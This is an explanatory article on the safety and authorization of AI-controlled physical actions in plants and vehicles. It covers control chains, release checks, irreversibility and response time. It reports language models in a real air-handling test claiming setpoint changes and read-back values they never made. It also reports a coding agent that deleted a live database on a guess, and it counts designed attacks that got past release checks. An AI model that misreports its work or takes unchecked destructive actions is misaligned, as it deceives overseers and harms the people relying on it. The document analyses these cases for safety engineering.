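# Safety and authorization of AI-controlled physical actions

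## How a command reaches equipment and where AI enters

AI-controlled physical actions are movements of equipment that start from a command an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposed or sent, such as opening a valve, braking a vehicle or changing the speed of a production line. The safety of such an action depends on whether it could hurt people, damage equipment or release something harmful. The action is authorized if someone entitled to decide has allowed it under stated conditions. Neither concern is new to factories, power plants and waterworks, which have run under automatic control for decades. Their engineers built several layers of protection around that control long before anyone connected a language model to it.

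Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems among its examples. AI systems nearly always act on the physical world through existing OT, so it helps to know first how a command reaches equipment without AI.

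### From the screen to the valve

Suppose an operator wants to set valve V-101, on the pipe that fills a tank, to 40% open. She selects the valve on a human-machine interface, a screen that displays the state of the plant and accepts changes, then types 40 and confirms. Her entry goes to the supervisory system, the software that oversees many pieces of equipment. This is usually a distributed control system (DCS) on a single site such as a refinery, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system for equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and power grids. According to NIST, the supervisory computers in both systems send targets to controllers in the field and collect readings from them. A SCADA control center might poll its sites every 5 seconds or every 60 seconds.

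The controller next to V-101 is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a fixed, fast cycle. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical effects, describes the cycle as input, compute, output. The PLC reads its sensors, evaluates its program using stored values and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the equipment. The number 40 is stored in a memory location, and the program takes it into account on the next cycle before commanding the valve. The names of these locations vary between makes of PLC, and software that writes to the wrong one can move the wrong machine. *PLCBench* gives the example of a command to start a pump, which one make might store under a readable name and another in a register known only by its number.

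Before acting on the 40, the program normally checks some conditions. A permissive is a condition that must be proved true before an action may start, such as the tank's outlet line being ready. An interlock prevents an action or forces a stop while a stated condition holds, such as the tank being more than 90% full. While that interlock is active, V-101 stays shut, whatever the operator typed.

If nothing blocks the command, the PLC converts it into an electrical signal. On a common type of analog circuit, 4 milliamps means fully closed and 20 means fully open, so a command of 40% open becomes 4 + 0.40 × 16 = 10.4 milliamps. The signal goes to the valve's motor, which is an actuator, a device that turns a command into movement or energy. The motor turns the valve stem over several seconds. A position sensor on the stem sends back a reading, perhaps 39.8%. The PLC reads it on a later cycle,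 and the supervisory system shows it on the operator's screen.

That reading confirms only the position of the stem. The flow at 40% depends on the pressure, the shape of the valve and whether the pipe is partly blocked, so a flow meter is needed to measure it. Operators therefore often enter a setpoint instead of a valve position. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold, say 12 cubic meters an hour. The PLC compares the measured flow with the target and moves the valve as needed, which engineers call a closed loop. Loops can be nested, so that a controller for the tank's level calculates the setpoint for the flow controller. A person or program that commands the valve position directly, rather than changing a setpoint, takes over the controller's job of adjusting the valve.

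A safety instrumented system uses sensors, logic and actuators separate from the ordinary controls to bring a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. For the tank, it might consist of a level switch, a logic unit and a second valve further up the pipe. If the level passes the limit, the second valve closes, even if V-101 has jammed open or the PLC has failed. NIST notes that older designs kept the safety system physically apart from the rest of the control system, with no network connection, while some modern ones let the two exchange information. Connecting them is convenient, but it could also let a fault or an intruder in the ordinary controls reach the safety system.

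### The same chain in a vehicle

A driverless car has most of the same links under different names. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within defined limits, such as certain roads or certain weather. Cameras, radar and other sensors supply the readings. Software uses them to estimate what is around the car and how it is moving, and a planner picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds. This plan is roughly equivalent to a setpoint. A motion controller turns it into a steering angle and an acceleration, further controllers drive the steering motor and the brakes, and sensors on the wheels and steering report what the car did. The main difference from the tank is that nobody types the command, because the car generates every target itself in a loop that runs many times a second.

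In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. If a parked truck blocks the lane, for example, that person might confirm that the car may cross the lane line to pass it. This answer enters the chain at the planning step, and the car still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes instead.

In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated an excavator of about 30 tonnes that takes commands from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model proposes a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. Conventional software converts this proposal into an exact motion for four joints (swing, boom, arm and bucket). An executor then feeds that motion to the hydraulic controller, so the model never operates the hydraulic valves directly.

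In each of these chains, release is the moment when a command passes from the system that decides to the equipment that moves. A release check is a component outside the AI that every command must pass before release. Where to put the check and what it must examine depend on how far down the chain the AI reaches.

### Four levels of AI involvement

| Level | What the AI does about V-101 | What still stands between the AI and the valve |
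|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Suggests 40% to the operator | A person, and then the entire control system |
| 2. Bounded setpoints | Changes the flow target, within limits | The limits, the PLC's control loop and its interlocks |
| 3. Direct commands | Sets the valve position itself, over and over | Interlocks and the safety instrumented system |
| 4. Control logic | Rewrites the PLC program that moves the valve | Any review before the program is loaded, and the safety instrumented system |

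Several of the plant "agents" that vendors released in 2026 only advise. Emerson (2026), which makes control systems for power and water plants, introduced five in July. One monitors start-up sequences. At an early site, it traced a stalled sequence to a failed permissive in seconds, which the company says would previously have taken hours. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant, piloted by Chevron and TotalEnergies, that warned operators an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. The agents that Emerson (2026) announced on December 1 are even further from the equipment because they work inside simulation and refinery-planning software at a user's direction.

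An approval step may be all that separates a suggestion from a command, though. Emerson's July agents, for example, act once a human approves. In October the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported on agents under development at Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, with people still making the critical decisions. A TechTarget feature sensibly suggests that buyers of any such product ask whether the agent is recommending, routing, monitoring or acting.

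The best documented example of bounded setpoint changes comes from a Korean research institute. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a real air-handling plant of the kind that dehumidifies industrial dry rooms. In each run, the model had one goal, such as raising the dew point of the air into a band three degrees wide, and permission to change one setpoint. Every command went through fixed software that acted as a release check. The software checked that the setpoint was on the list for that run, the value was in range, no person had recently made a change, and the step, hourly change and total change were small enough. If all these checks passed, it wrote the value to the plant and read it back.

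The models got the plant into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. Along the way they sent 61 commands, and the check refused 25 of them: 15 named a setpoint that was off limits, 9 exceeded the limit on total change, and 1 was too large a step. The refusals are less serious than their number suggests, because the researchers hadn't told the models which setpoint they could use, and the models had to learn it from the refusals. It is more troubling that in at least four runs the models reported changes they had never made. In one, a model sent nothing for more than three hours while reporting five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Anyone supervising such a system needs the plant's own record of what changed, because the AI's account can be made up.

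Some applications fall somewhere between bounded setpoints and direct commands. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes software at a frozen french fry producer that continuously picks the most efficient combination of compressors, condensers and evaporators and applies it. The company reports a 17% gain in energy efficiency and savings of about $130,000 a year per site. Switching on a compressor goes further than adjusting a setpoint, but the software doesn't control a valve's position from moment to moment.

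AI already controls process equipment directly in commercial use, mostly through reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns a control strategy by trial and reward. These systems do not use language models. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an early test at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant, where the AI took over two valves on a distillation column. Operators had been adjusting those valves by hand because the plant's existing automation could not handle changes in the weather. Yokogawa (2025) announced that similar agents now control gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's interlocks were left intact. Yokogawa (2026) announced in Japanese that AI functions, which used to require a special project, would be standard in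 its CENTUM R7.02 control system from November 19. Driverless cars are also designed for direct AI control.

Rewriting control logic is the level with the least evidence from working plants. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI rewriting a plant's program while the plant runs, though a company could be doing it without publishing anything. There is research on AI-written PLC programs. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran such programs against simulated machinery, with 100 tasks in motion control and material handling and 473 combinations of task and operating condition. It scored success and safety violations separately. Some programs that had already passed a common check of their format and their inputs and outputs still failed the task or broke a safety condition once the simulated equipment started to move.

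Many interlocks are written in the PLC program, so an AI with permission to rewrite the program, unlike one that can only change setpoints, can delete the conditions that would have stopped a bad command. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies, recommends points for human intervention wherever AI updates control logic.

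### Safe and authorized are different things

A command can be harmless without being authorized, or approved without being safe.

| | Authorized | Not authorized |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A driverless taxi takes a passenger to the address she booked, within the speed limit | An excavator dumps soil smoothly, with nobody nearby, at the wrong site |
| **Unsafe** | A supervisor approves an order that will overfill a tank | A warehouse truck that nobody dispatched drives at full speed into an aisle where people are working |

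The protections in the V-101 chain mostly deal with the bottom row. A high-level interlock responds to the level in the tank, regardless of whether the command came from the shift supervisor, an AI that made a mistake or an intruder, so it protects against the approved order to overfill. This kind of protection is useless in the excavator case, because the soil lands in the wrong place while every joint stays within its limits.

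Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested how well several versions of a release check stopped attacks, 504 of which could have produced an unauthorized movement. All 504 got through when there was no check, and all 504 got through a check that examined only the physics of the motion. A check on the format of the command and the limits of the mission cut the number to 240, and adding the physics check didn't reduce it further. The researchers designed the attacks themselves, so the counts don't predict how often unauthorized movements would happen on a building site. The physics check wasn't faulty, but it tests for physical hazards rather than authorization. The researchers kept it because their suite also included a hazardous target that the operator had authorized, which only a physical check can catch.

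A milder case occurred on real equipment in the Korean air-handling runs, where 11 of the refused commands were attempts by the model to change the chilled-water setpoint. According to the plant's own operating knowledge, that setpoint should be adjusted together with the one the model was allowed to use, so the requests were reasonable engineering. The check was still right to refuse them because they were outside the permission for the run.

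*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, uses the word authorization more broadly. It argues that the safety of AI in the physical world "is also an authorization problem", meaning that before a proposed action becomes physical, something independent of the AI should establish that the picture of the world is valid, that the action is feasible and within operating limits, that a fallback exists, and that someone can audit the decision later. These are good requirements, but most concern safety, and a command could meet all of them without anyone having permission to give it. Permission can also end while the physical situation stays the same. For example, if the operator closes a dump site while an excavator is swinging a full bucket toward it, the motion is no longer authorized, even though it is as safe as it was a second earlier.

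## Why a wrong physical action is hard to undo

One of the simplest errors in an automated system is sending a correct command to the wrong target. Software deletes the live database instead of the test copy, or opens valve V-102 when the order was for V-101. The error is the same in both cases, but the damage and how much of it can be undone depend on the target.

### One mistake in four places

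The truck and the packing line in this table are invented examples. The database and the valve have real counterparts.

| The error | What is lost, and how soon | Who is exposed | What a reversing command restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the live database instead of the test copy | Records, within seconds | Customers and staff who need the records | Everything up to the last good backup |
| Opens a valve on a full pipe instead of an empty one | The contents, from the first second until someone closes it | Workers nearby, then people downwind | The valve's position |
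| Sends truck 12 down the aisle instead of truck 21 | Whatever is in the way, within a few seconds | Anyone in the aisle | The truck's position |
| Starts the sealer at station 3 of a packing line instead of station 5 | Every box sealed empty until someone notices | Mostly the product | The sealer's setting, while the boxes stay sealed |

The database error happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 issued a delete command, guessing that it would affect only the staging area, where the company tests changes. It erased the live database. The founder, quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), said a single command also destroyed the backups. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume and that the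 newest surviving restore point was months old. Staff rebuilt bookings by hand but never recovered some of the data. Antipov (2026), writing in Russian, reported that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups again recovered only part of the data.

So digital losses can be permanent too, but in both cases the damage depended on how someone had arranged the backups. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have made the same error a nuisance, whereas no backup can undo a gas release.

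Human mistakes, made without any AI, show how hard a wrong physical action can be to undo. In October 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened a pipe joint about five feet from the correct one, releasing pressurized hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. According to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026), responders took nearly an hour to put the joint back together, and by then more than 27,000 pounds of gas had escaped. One worker died at the joint and another died downwind in the next unit. Two neighboring cities told residents to stay indoors. The board adds that releases from opening the wrong equipment are common in the refining and chemical industries.

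A similar error probably led to the 2004 explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois. According to AIChE (2013), the American chemical engineers' institute, an operator apparently meant to drain a reactor that had just been cleaned but went to one where the reaction was still running. An interlock held the valve shut because the reactor was under pressure, but the operator apparently bypassed it. Five workers died, and the CSB's *Formosa Plastics Vinyl Chloride Explosion* reports that fires burned for several days.

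The truck leaves the least time to react. At 2 meters per second, it travels 4 meters before a bystander finds the stop button, and it still needs distance to brake. The packing line allows more time because its losses build up gradually. At 40 boxes a minute, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten minutes produces 400 sealed empty boxes. Someone can cut these open and repack them, but if the station bends metal parts instead, the wrongly bent parts are scrap.

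### Reversing the device and reversing the effect

A closed valve looks the same on the operator's screen whether or not a tank has just drained through it onto the ground, so it is easy to mistake reversing a command for reversing its physical effects.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring what an AI agent has changed: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. They wrote these conditions for software, but the gas release at Deer Park met none of them. A record of which joints were closed could not restore the released gas, closing the joint took an emergency crew, and people had already breathed the gas.

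Their experiments also show that restoring an earlier state can cause new damage. If an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone restores the original file, the colleague's paragraph is lost. Plants have the same problem because other equipment keeps responding after a wrong action. If valve V-101 opens by mistake, downstream controllers adjust to the extra flow, and closing the valve disturbs them again. On a long pipeline, closing a valve too fast can cause a damaging pressure surge. The reversing command is also a physical action and needs the same checks as the first command.

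*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for AI agents, saves a snapshot before any destructive action so that the system can roll back. Rollback covers only what the system controls, so the design relies on checks beforehand for effects outside it. Nearly all the effects that matter from a command to a valve or a truck are outside the system's control. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, leaves elapsed time out of its rollback decisions because nobody can recover it. That is reasonable for software, but in a plant the harm often happens during that time.

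Reversing a physical action may not undo the damage it caused. On September 21, 2017, construction work in Bremanger, western Norway, blocked the outflow from Risevatnet, a lake that supplies a fish farm. The Riselva, the small river that flows out of the lake, was dry from 16:00 to 18:23. The contractor's workers arrived at 18:17 and restored the flow in six minutes, but the fish that had died would take years to replace. The Norwegian water regulator, NVE, fined the company 400,000 kroner after photographs showed dead salmon, trout and eels of several ages (*Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, 2019).

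### The Bremanger dam

On April 7, 2025, hackers got into the control system of the dam on the same lake and fully opened a valve, which stayed open for four hours before anyone noticed. No AI was involved. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (Adomaitis and Fouché, 2025) reports that no one was injured and that the Russian embassy called the accusation unfounded.

WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) reports a flow of 497 liters per second above the required minimum, or about 7,200 cubic meters over four hours. The riverbed can carry 20,000 liters per second. If the minimum was still the 370 liters per second that NVE's 2017 license set for April, the total flow was about 870 liters per second, or 4% of the riverbed's capacity.

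The size of the riverbed, much more than the response, prevented harm. A four-hour response would have been far too slow on a river that floods in thirty minutes. The case also shows that an irreversible action doesn't always cause damage. The water never went back into the lake, but no damage was reported, according to Water Power Magazine. An earlier water shortage lasting less than two and a half hours had done far more harm to the same river than this four-hour excess.

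It helps to grade an action by the time and cost of undoing it and the harm that remains afterward, because a label of "reversible" or "irreversible" can't capture these differences.

| Event | Time to undo | Cost | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremanger valve, 2025 | 4 hours, until someone noticed | Little beyond closing the valve | None reported |
| Riselva, 2017 | 2 hours 23 minutes, including 6 minutes of repair | A minor repair, then a fine of 400,000 kroner | Dead fish of several ages |
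| PocketOS database, 2026 | Hours of disruption | Rebuilding records by hand | Some data from the previous months |
| Deer Park joint, 2024 | Nearly an hour | About $12.3 million in lost use of equipment | Two deaths |

Judged by time alone, Deer Park would look less serious than the dam. People can also grade the same action differently. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When one of the two reviewed 148 ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the original labels. Some of the disagreement was over who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. A plant that grades its commands should therefore write down what each grade assumes, such as a crew on site or a spare part in stock.

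One practical use of grading is to ask for an undo plan before approving an action. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps before a software agent's action runs, so that a person can inspect them. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish outlet ETN that an AI should have to present such a plan before it changes an industrial network. For some physical commands the plan would be blank, so the approver would know beforehand that the action can't be undone.

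### Learning machines that get stuck

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into irreversibility early because a robot practicing alone eventually does something it can't undo. For example, if it knocks a block off the table, it can't continue practicing until a person picks the block up.

In *Learning to Undo* (2025), software learns which actions are reversible by recording its state before each action and checking whether it gets back there within a fixed number of steps. A return counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and a running average of the results is the estimated chance of getting back. The software has to take an irreversible action to learn that it is irreversible, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a tank of vinyl chloride.

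*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot that asks a person to reset the scene and identify when it got stuck. The robot stays stuck until the reset, so the person can find that moment by repeatedly halving the recording, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 steps. The robot also learns to give a low value to actions that lead to states where it gets stuck.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested how well methods like these hold up as a task leaves less room for error. In one simulation, a robot arm pushed objects to targets on a table, and the researchers moved the targets progressively closer to the edge. Without outside resets, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the object out of reach.

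We can infer little from the percentages about an industrial controller, which has usually finished most of its learning before anyone connects it to equipment. The shelf result is more useful because the robot was just as clumsy with the shelf, but the change to its surroundings made its mistakes recoverable. A containment wall around a storage tank does the same for spills.

Nearly every method the researchers tried, including the one from *Learning to Undo*, failed in a separate simulation where a strong pull could trap a moving object. The exception, a method that planned with a learned model of its surroundings, found a path fast enough to cross the trap safely, but only after getting stuck while exploring. The researchers also built a safety layer that could predict accurately which situations were recoverable, but it mostly succeeded only when the robot could still steer away from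 the danger.

Even a small risk of permanent harm matters because it accumulates with repeated actions. If each action has a chance ε of causing permanent harm, the chance of completing n actions safely is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per action, the chance of completing 1,000 actions safely is about 37%. A controller that acts once a minute would take 1,000 actions in under 17 hours.

### How sure is sure enough

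Suppose a correct command brings a gain G, a wrong one causes a loss L, and the chance of being wrong is p. On average, acting brings (1 − p)·G − p·L, which is positive only if p is less than G/(G + L).

Suppose the gain from a correct command, G, is 1,000. If the loss from a wrong one, L, is 2,000, acting is worthwhile on average as long as the command is wrong less than 1 time in 3. If L is 5,000,000, the limit drops to about 1 in 5,000. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time is well within the first limit, but its error rate is about 50 times the second.

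By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 15,000 trials without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 5,000, and even then only for conditions like those in the trials. By comparison, Joo and Kim's models sent 61 commands to the Korean air-handling plant.

The formula also treats G and L as falling on the same person. At Deer Park, one of the dead worked for a contractor that had nothing to do with the pipe, and the people sheltering indoors gained nothing from the maintenance. A company that counts only its own losses will accept a higher error rate than its neighbors would.

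A check can reduce the expected loss, but its value depends on whether it happens before or after the act. Let p be the probability that a command is wrong, L the loss a wrong command causes, d the share of errors the check detects, and r the share of the loss that can be recovered afterward. A check after the act is worth p·d·r·L minus the cost of the check. A check before the act is worth p·d·L minus the cost of the check and the cost of blocking correct commands.

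For example, suppose p is 1%, L is 50,000, d is 90%, and each check costs 20. Suppose also that the earlier check blocks 5% of correct commands, which costs about 50 per command on average.

| Share of the loss that is recoverable | Value of checking after | Value of checking before |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 408 | 380 |
| 50% | 205 | 380 |
| 10% | 25 | 380 |
| 0% | −20 | 380 |

Checking a command afterward works better than checking it beforehand when more than about 89% of the loss is recoverable, because it never delays a correct command. This is a reasonable argument for letting an AI edit documents freely and reviewing the changes later. As the recoverable fraction, r, approaches zero, a later check still takes effort and shows the operator what happened, but it recovers almost none of the loss.

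In practice, d may differ between an earlier check, which has to rely on a prediction, and a later one, which can use measurements. Very large losses also require very good checks. If L is 5,000,000, a check that catches 90% of errors lowers the 1% error rate to about 0.1%, which is still five times too high. The check would have to catch about 98% of errors, even if it never blocked a correct command.

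Waiting for more information can work like a check before the act. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that if developing a piece of land is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

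With the same illustrative numbers, acting immediately when p is 1% and L is 50,000 brings 990 − 500 = 490 on average. Waiting ten minutes for a flow reading that settles the question costs 100 in lost production and brings 990 − 100 = 890 on average. But if a mistake would cost only 50 to put right, acting immediately brings about 990, so waiting wastes money.

### How much time there is

How much of a loss can be recovered often depends on how quickly someone responds. Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following an international standard, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not operate. Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and moving the equipment must together take less time than that.

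Suppose a wrong command starts filling the V-101 tank at 2 cubic meters a minute. The tank has 12 cubic meters of spare room, so it will overflow in 6 minutes. If detection takes 1 minute, the operator takes 4 to respond and the valve takes 1.5 to close, the flow stops after 6.5 minutes, so the tank overflows even though every part of the system worked as designed.

If the flow stays at its full rate until the valve shuts, 1 cubic meter spills. The flow would drop somewhat as the valve closed, so the tank might just avoid overflowing. An engineer wouldn't count on that, because some valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly shut.

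An automatic trip removes the operator's 4 minutes and cuts the total to 2.5 minutes, well within the limit. Lowering the filling rate to 1.5 cubic meters a minute would also help, because it allows 8 minutes to respond. Where a plant lets an AI change setpoints, the hazard is that the AI could raise the rate instead. An increase to 3 cubic meters a minute might be within the permitted range, but it cuts the available time to 4 minutes. Anyone who approved that range on the assumption that an operator could step in would then be wrong, even though the AI had crossed no limit.

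A safety system that waits for a threshold also can't use the whole process safety time, because the time available for its response starts only when the process reaches the trip point (PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue*, 2025). If the tank's high-level switch sits 4 cubic meters above the starting level, 2 of the 6 minutes have passed before it reacts. Even specialists find the term "process safety time" confusing. A member of the committee for the process industry's safety standard said on a Kenexis (2025) podcast that people often misuse it, and that the committee was adding a new term, maximum equipment response time, for how fast the equipment must respond.

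Even a fast valve helps only if someone or something notices the problem. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank gauge stuck and the control room's display stopped changing. An accident diagram published by the European Commission's research center, the JRC, shows how that disabled the alarms, which relied on the same gauge. A separate high-level switch was in the wrong position. The tank overflowed, the vapor exploded, and 20 fuel tanks burned.

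Around moving machinery, there is often too little time for a person to intervene. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* discusses a robot without a cage, which has to stop before someone walking toward it can reach it. Safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, so a person 2 meters away would reach the robot in 1.25 seconds.

The worker at the Deer Park joint had practically no time, and nothing that started after the joint opened could have protected him. A written instruction told the crew to stop and get an operator before opening that piping, but they overlooked it. This is the strongest practical case for control before the consequence, because when the process safety time is shorter than the fastest possible response, only something that acts before release can prevent the harm.

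### When doing nothing is the mistake

A situation often changes even if the AI does nothing, so doing nothing isn't always the right response to doubt, either for the AI or for the check that supervises it.

In August 2023 a storm raised the river Glomma at the Braskereidfoss dam in Norway. Nobody was stationed at the dam at night, and operators in Lillehammer normally opened the floodgates remotely. Staff checked the site around midnight and left. Several alarms went off during the night, but the operators were dealing with critical situations elsewhere and were unaware of them. When staff returned at about 06:45, water was pouring over the gates, and they couldn't open them. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023) explains that water had got into the gatehouses and disabled the motors. Part of the dam gave way at 16:30,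 but nobody was hurt.

Opening the gates at Braskereidfoss in the early hours would have been routine, and the operators could have closed them again. By morning the delay had destroyed the equipment they needed to act, so they no longer had the choice that Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting assumes will remain available.

Some chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If an AI holds back the cooling water because a temperature reading might be wrong, the reaction may start producing heat faster than even full cooling can remove it.

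The earlier formula can include N, the loss if the action was needed and nobody took it. Acting now is worthwhile if p is smaller than (G + N)/(G + N + L). Suppose that unnecessary cooling spoils a batch worth 20,000, while a runaway reaction causes a loss of 5,000,000, with G still at 1,000. The limit on p is then 99.6%, so the AI should turn on the cooling unless it is almost certain that the reactor doesn't need it. In another case, opening a floodgate might drown people downstream, while leaving it shut might destroy the dam. If the loss is 5,000,000 either way, the limit is about 50%. No default is much help there, and the operator needs better information quickly.

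People therefore have to choose in advance which state each piece of equipment should go to when the system is unsure, instead of relying on "when in doubt, do nothing." The right choice may not be obvious even for a single valve. At Risevatnet, leaving the valve wide open did no reported damage, while shutting off the river's water could kill the fish. At Braskereidfoss, the investigators recommended an automatic regulator that opens the floodgates if the water passes its highest permitted level and the operators have not acted.

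## How AI systems come to propose wrong or unauthorized actions

An AI system can propose a harmful action even when it is working properly. Suppose the level gauge on tank V-101 reads 60% when the tank is 85% full. An AI that opens the valve to add more is responding sensibly to that reading, and a person who saw it would probably do the same. Other bad proposals occur even though the readings are correct, for example because the model predicts an action's effect badly or treats a stranger's note as an order. These causes need different fixes, and improving the model addresses only some of them.

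### A sensor that drifts

Sensors get dirty, wear out and lose their calibration. A sudden failure often produces an impossible reading that is easy to spot. Slow drift is harder to notice because every reading looks normal.

In November 2026 the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported on a test at the research institute RISE in which AI agents looked after a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill. The agents could monitor the kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. The humidity sensor then gradually began to show false values. None of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the drying damaged the simulated timber. The magazine doesn't name the models, so it's unclear whether a stronger one would have done better.

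It also doesn't explain in detail why every model missed the fault, but a control loop can hide drift almost completely. Suppose the target humidity is 60% and the sensor's reading drifts upward by one percentage point a day. After ten days the air is at 50%, but the screen still shows 60% because the controller has been drying the air to keep the reading on target. An alarm set for readings outside 55% to 65% would not go off. Boards may crack because the surface of the wood dries faster than the core.

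The reading is r = h + b, where h is the true humidity and b is the sensor's error. A reading of 60 could mean 60 + 0 or 50 + 10, and reasoning about r alone cannot distinguish the two. That requires another measurement that depends on h but not on b, such as a second sensor or the weight of a sample board. If the sensor reads too high, the kiln's air vents might also provide a clue, since they would be open wider than at the same stage of earlier batches. An agent could use that clue only if it had data on both the current and the normal vent positions.

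Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is only as good as the information its tools give it. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, is normal in a timber kiln but could indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is therefore working on labelling each measurement with the quantity measured, the sensor's location, the unit and the plausible range. This should prevent many misreadings, but it wouldn't be enough to catch the drift in the example above, because 60% is a plausible humidity. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, so more detailed results may follow.

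### Missing physics

An AI can be wrong about what its command will do even when its readings are accurate. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, July 2025) describes a laboratory test in which language models controlled two small heaters. They had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan blew on one of them. The model proposed a power for each heater, up to 0.3 watts, for the next 30 seconds. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether the power was within limits, and sent bad proposals back for another try.

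Some of the mistakes were basic. One answer gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter, which would have overheated the hotter one. Another ignored the heat that escapes into the room. By the study's figures, running a heater at 0.291 watts for 30 seconds would warm it by about 4.4°C if no heat escaped. But a heater that starts at 32°C in a 20°C room would warm by only about 0.9°C, because it loses heat nearly as fast as it receives it.

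The researchers also compared a model's temperature predictions with a proper calculation. The model's prediction was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Such errors arose partly because a model would calculate the whole period in a single step, even though the rate of heat loss changes as the heater warms.

The study compared the language models with a PID controller, the standard industrial formula for this kind of job. The table shows the average distance from the target temperature, in degrees.

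| | PID controller | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Simulated heaters | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The paper calls the performance similar, which is reasonable for the real heaters, but in the simulation the model's error was about three times as large. GPT-4o, a newer model, made smoother changes but had a larger error of 0.82. Two Llama models running on a local computer did even worse.

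The models did much better on a task without physics. They received a map of a machine's possible states and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation. The maps had between 4 and 25 states. Depending on the map's size, GPT-4o found a valid route on the first try in 80% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini always succeeded within five retries. A small Llama model found a route on only 30% of the largest maps, even with retries.

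The 100% result is weaker evidence for plant control than it appears. The researchers generated the maps at random rather than from a plant's alarms and interlocks, and an ordinary search algorithm would find the shortest route every time. The heaters were also a small, slow system with one target. All the models in the study are several generations old, so the kinds of error they made now matter more than their scores.

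FactoryBench (Merzouki et al., 2026), a test built from the sensor data of two industrial robot arms, separately tests whether a model can identify the current state, predict the effect of an intervention, work out what would have happened otherwise, and decide what to do. For the tank, the questions might be how full it is, what happens if V-101 goes to 40%, whether the tank would have overflowed at 60%, and which setting to choose. The heater models had the exact temperatures, so they had no trouble with the first kind of question, but they often got the second kind wrong.

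### A plant that doesn't wait

While a language model works on its answer, the plant keeps running on the previous command. On the real heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz's system took an average of 34 seconds to reach a decision and once took 73. Each plan was meant to cover only the next 30 seconds, so the temperatures it was based on were usually out of date by the time it arrived. The checking agents rejected more proposals because of this mismatch, which delayed the next decision further.

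In the simulation, the researchers could pause the heaters while the model worked, and the average time fell to 12 seconds. The checkers had sent back 20 of GPT-3.5's proposals on the real heaters because they broke the power limits, but they sent back none for that reason in the simulation. A test that pauses the plant can therefore make a model look faster and more careful than it would be in use.

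The 34-second delay would matter on the V-101 tank too. At a filling rate of 2 cubic meters a minute, about 1.1 cubic meters would enter the tank in that time. If the AI found room for exactly one more cubic meter and then took that long to decide to close the valve, the tank would already be overfilled.

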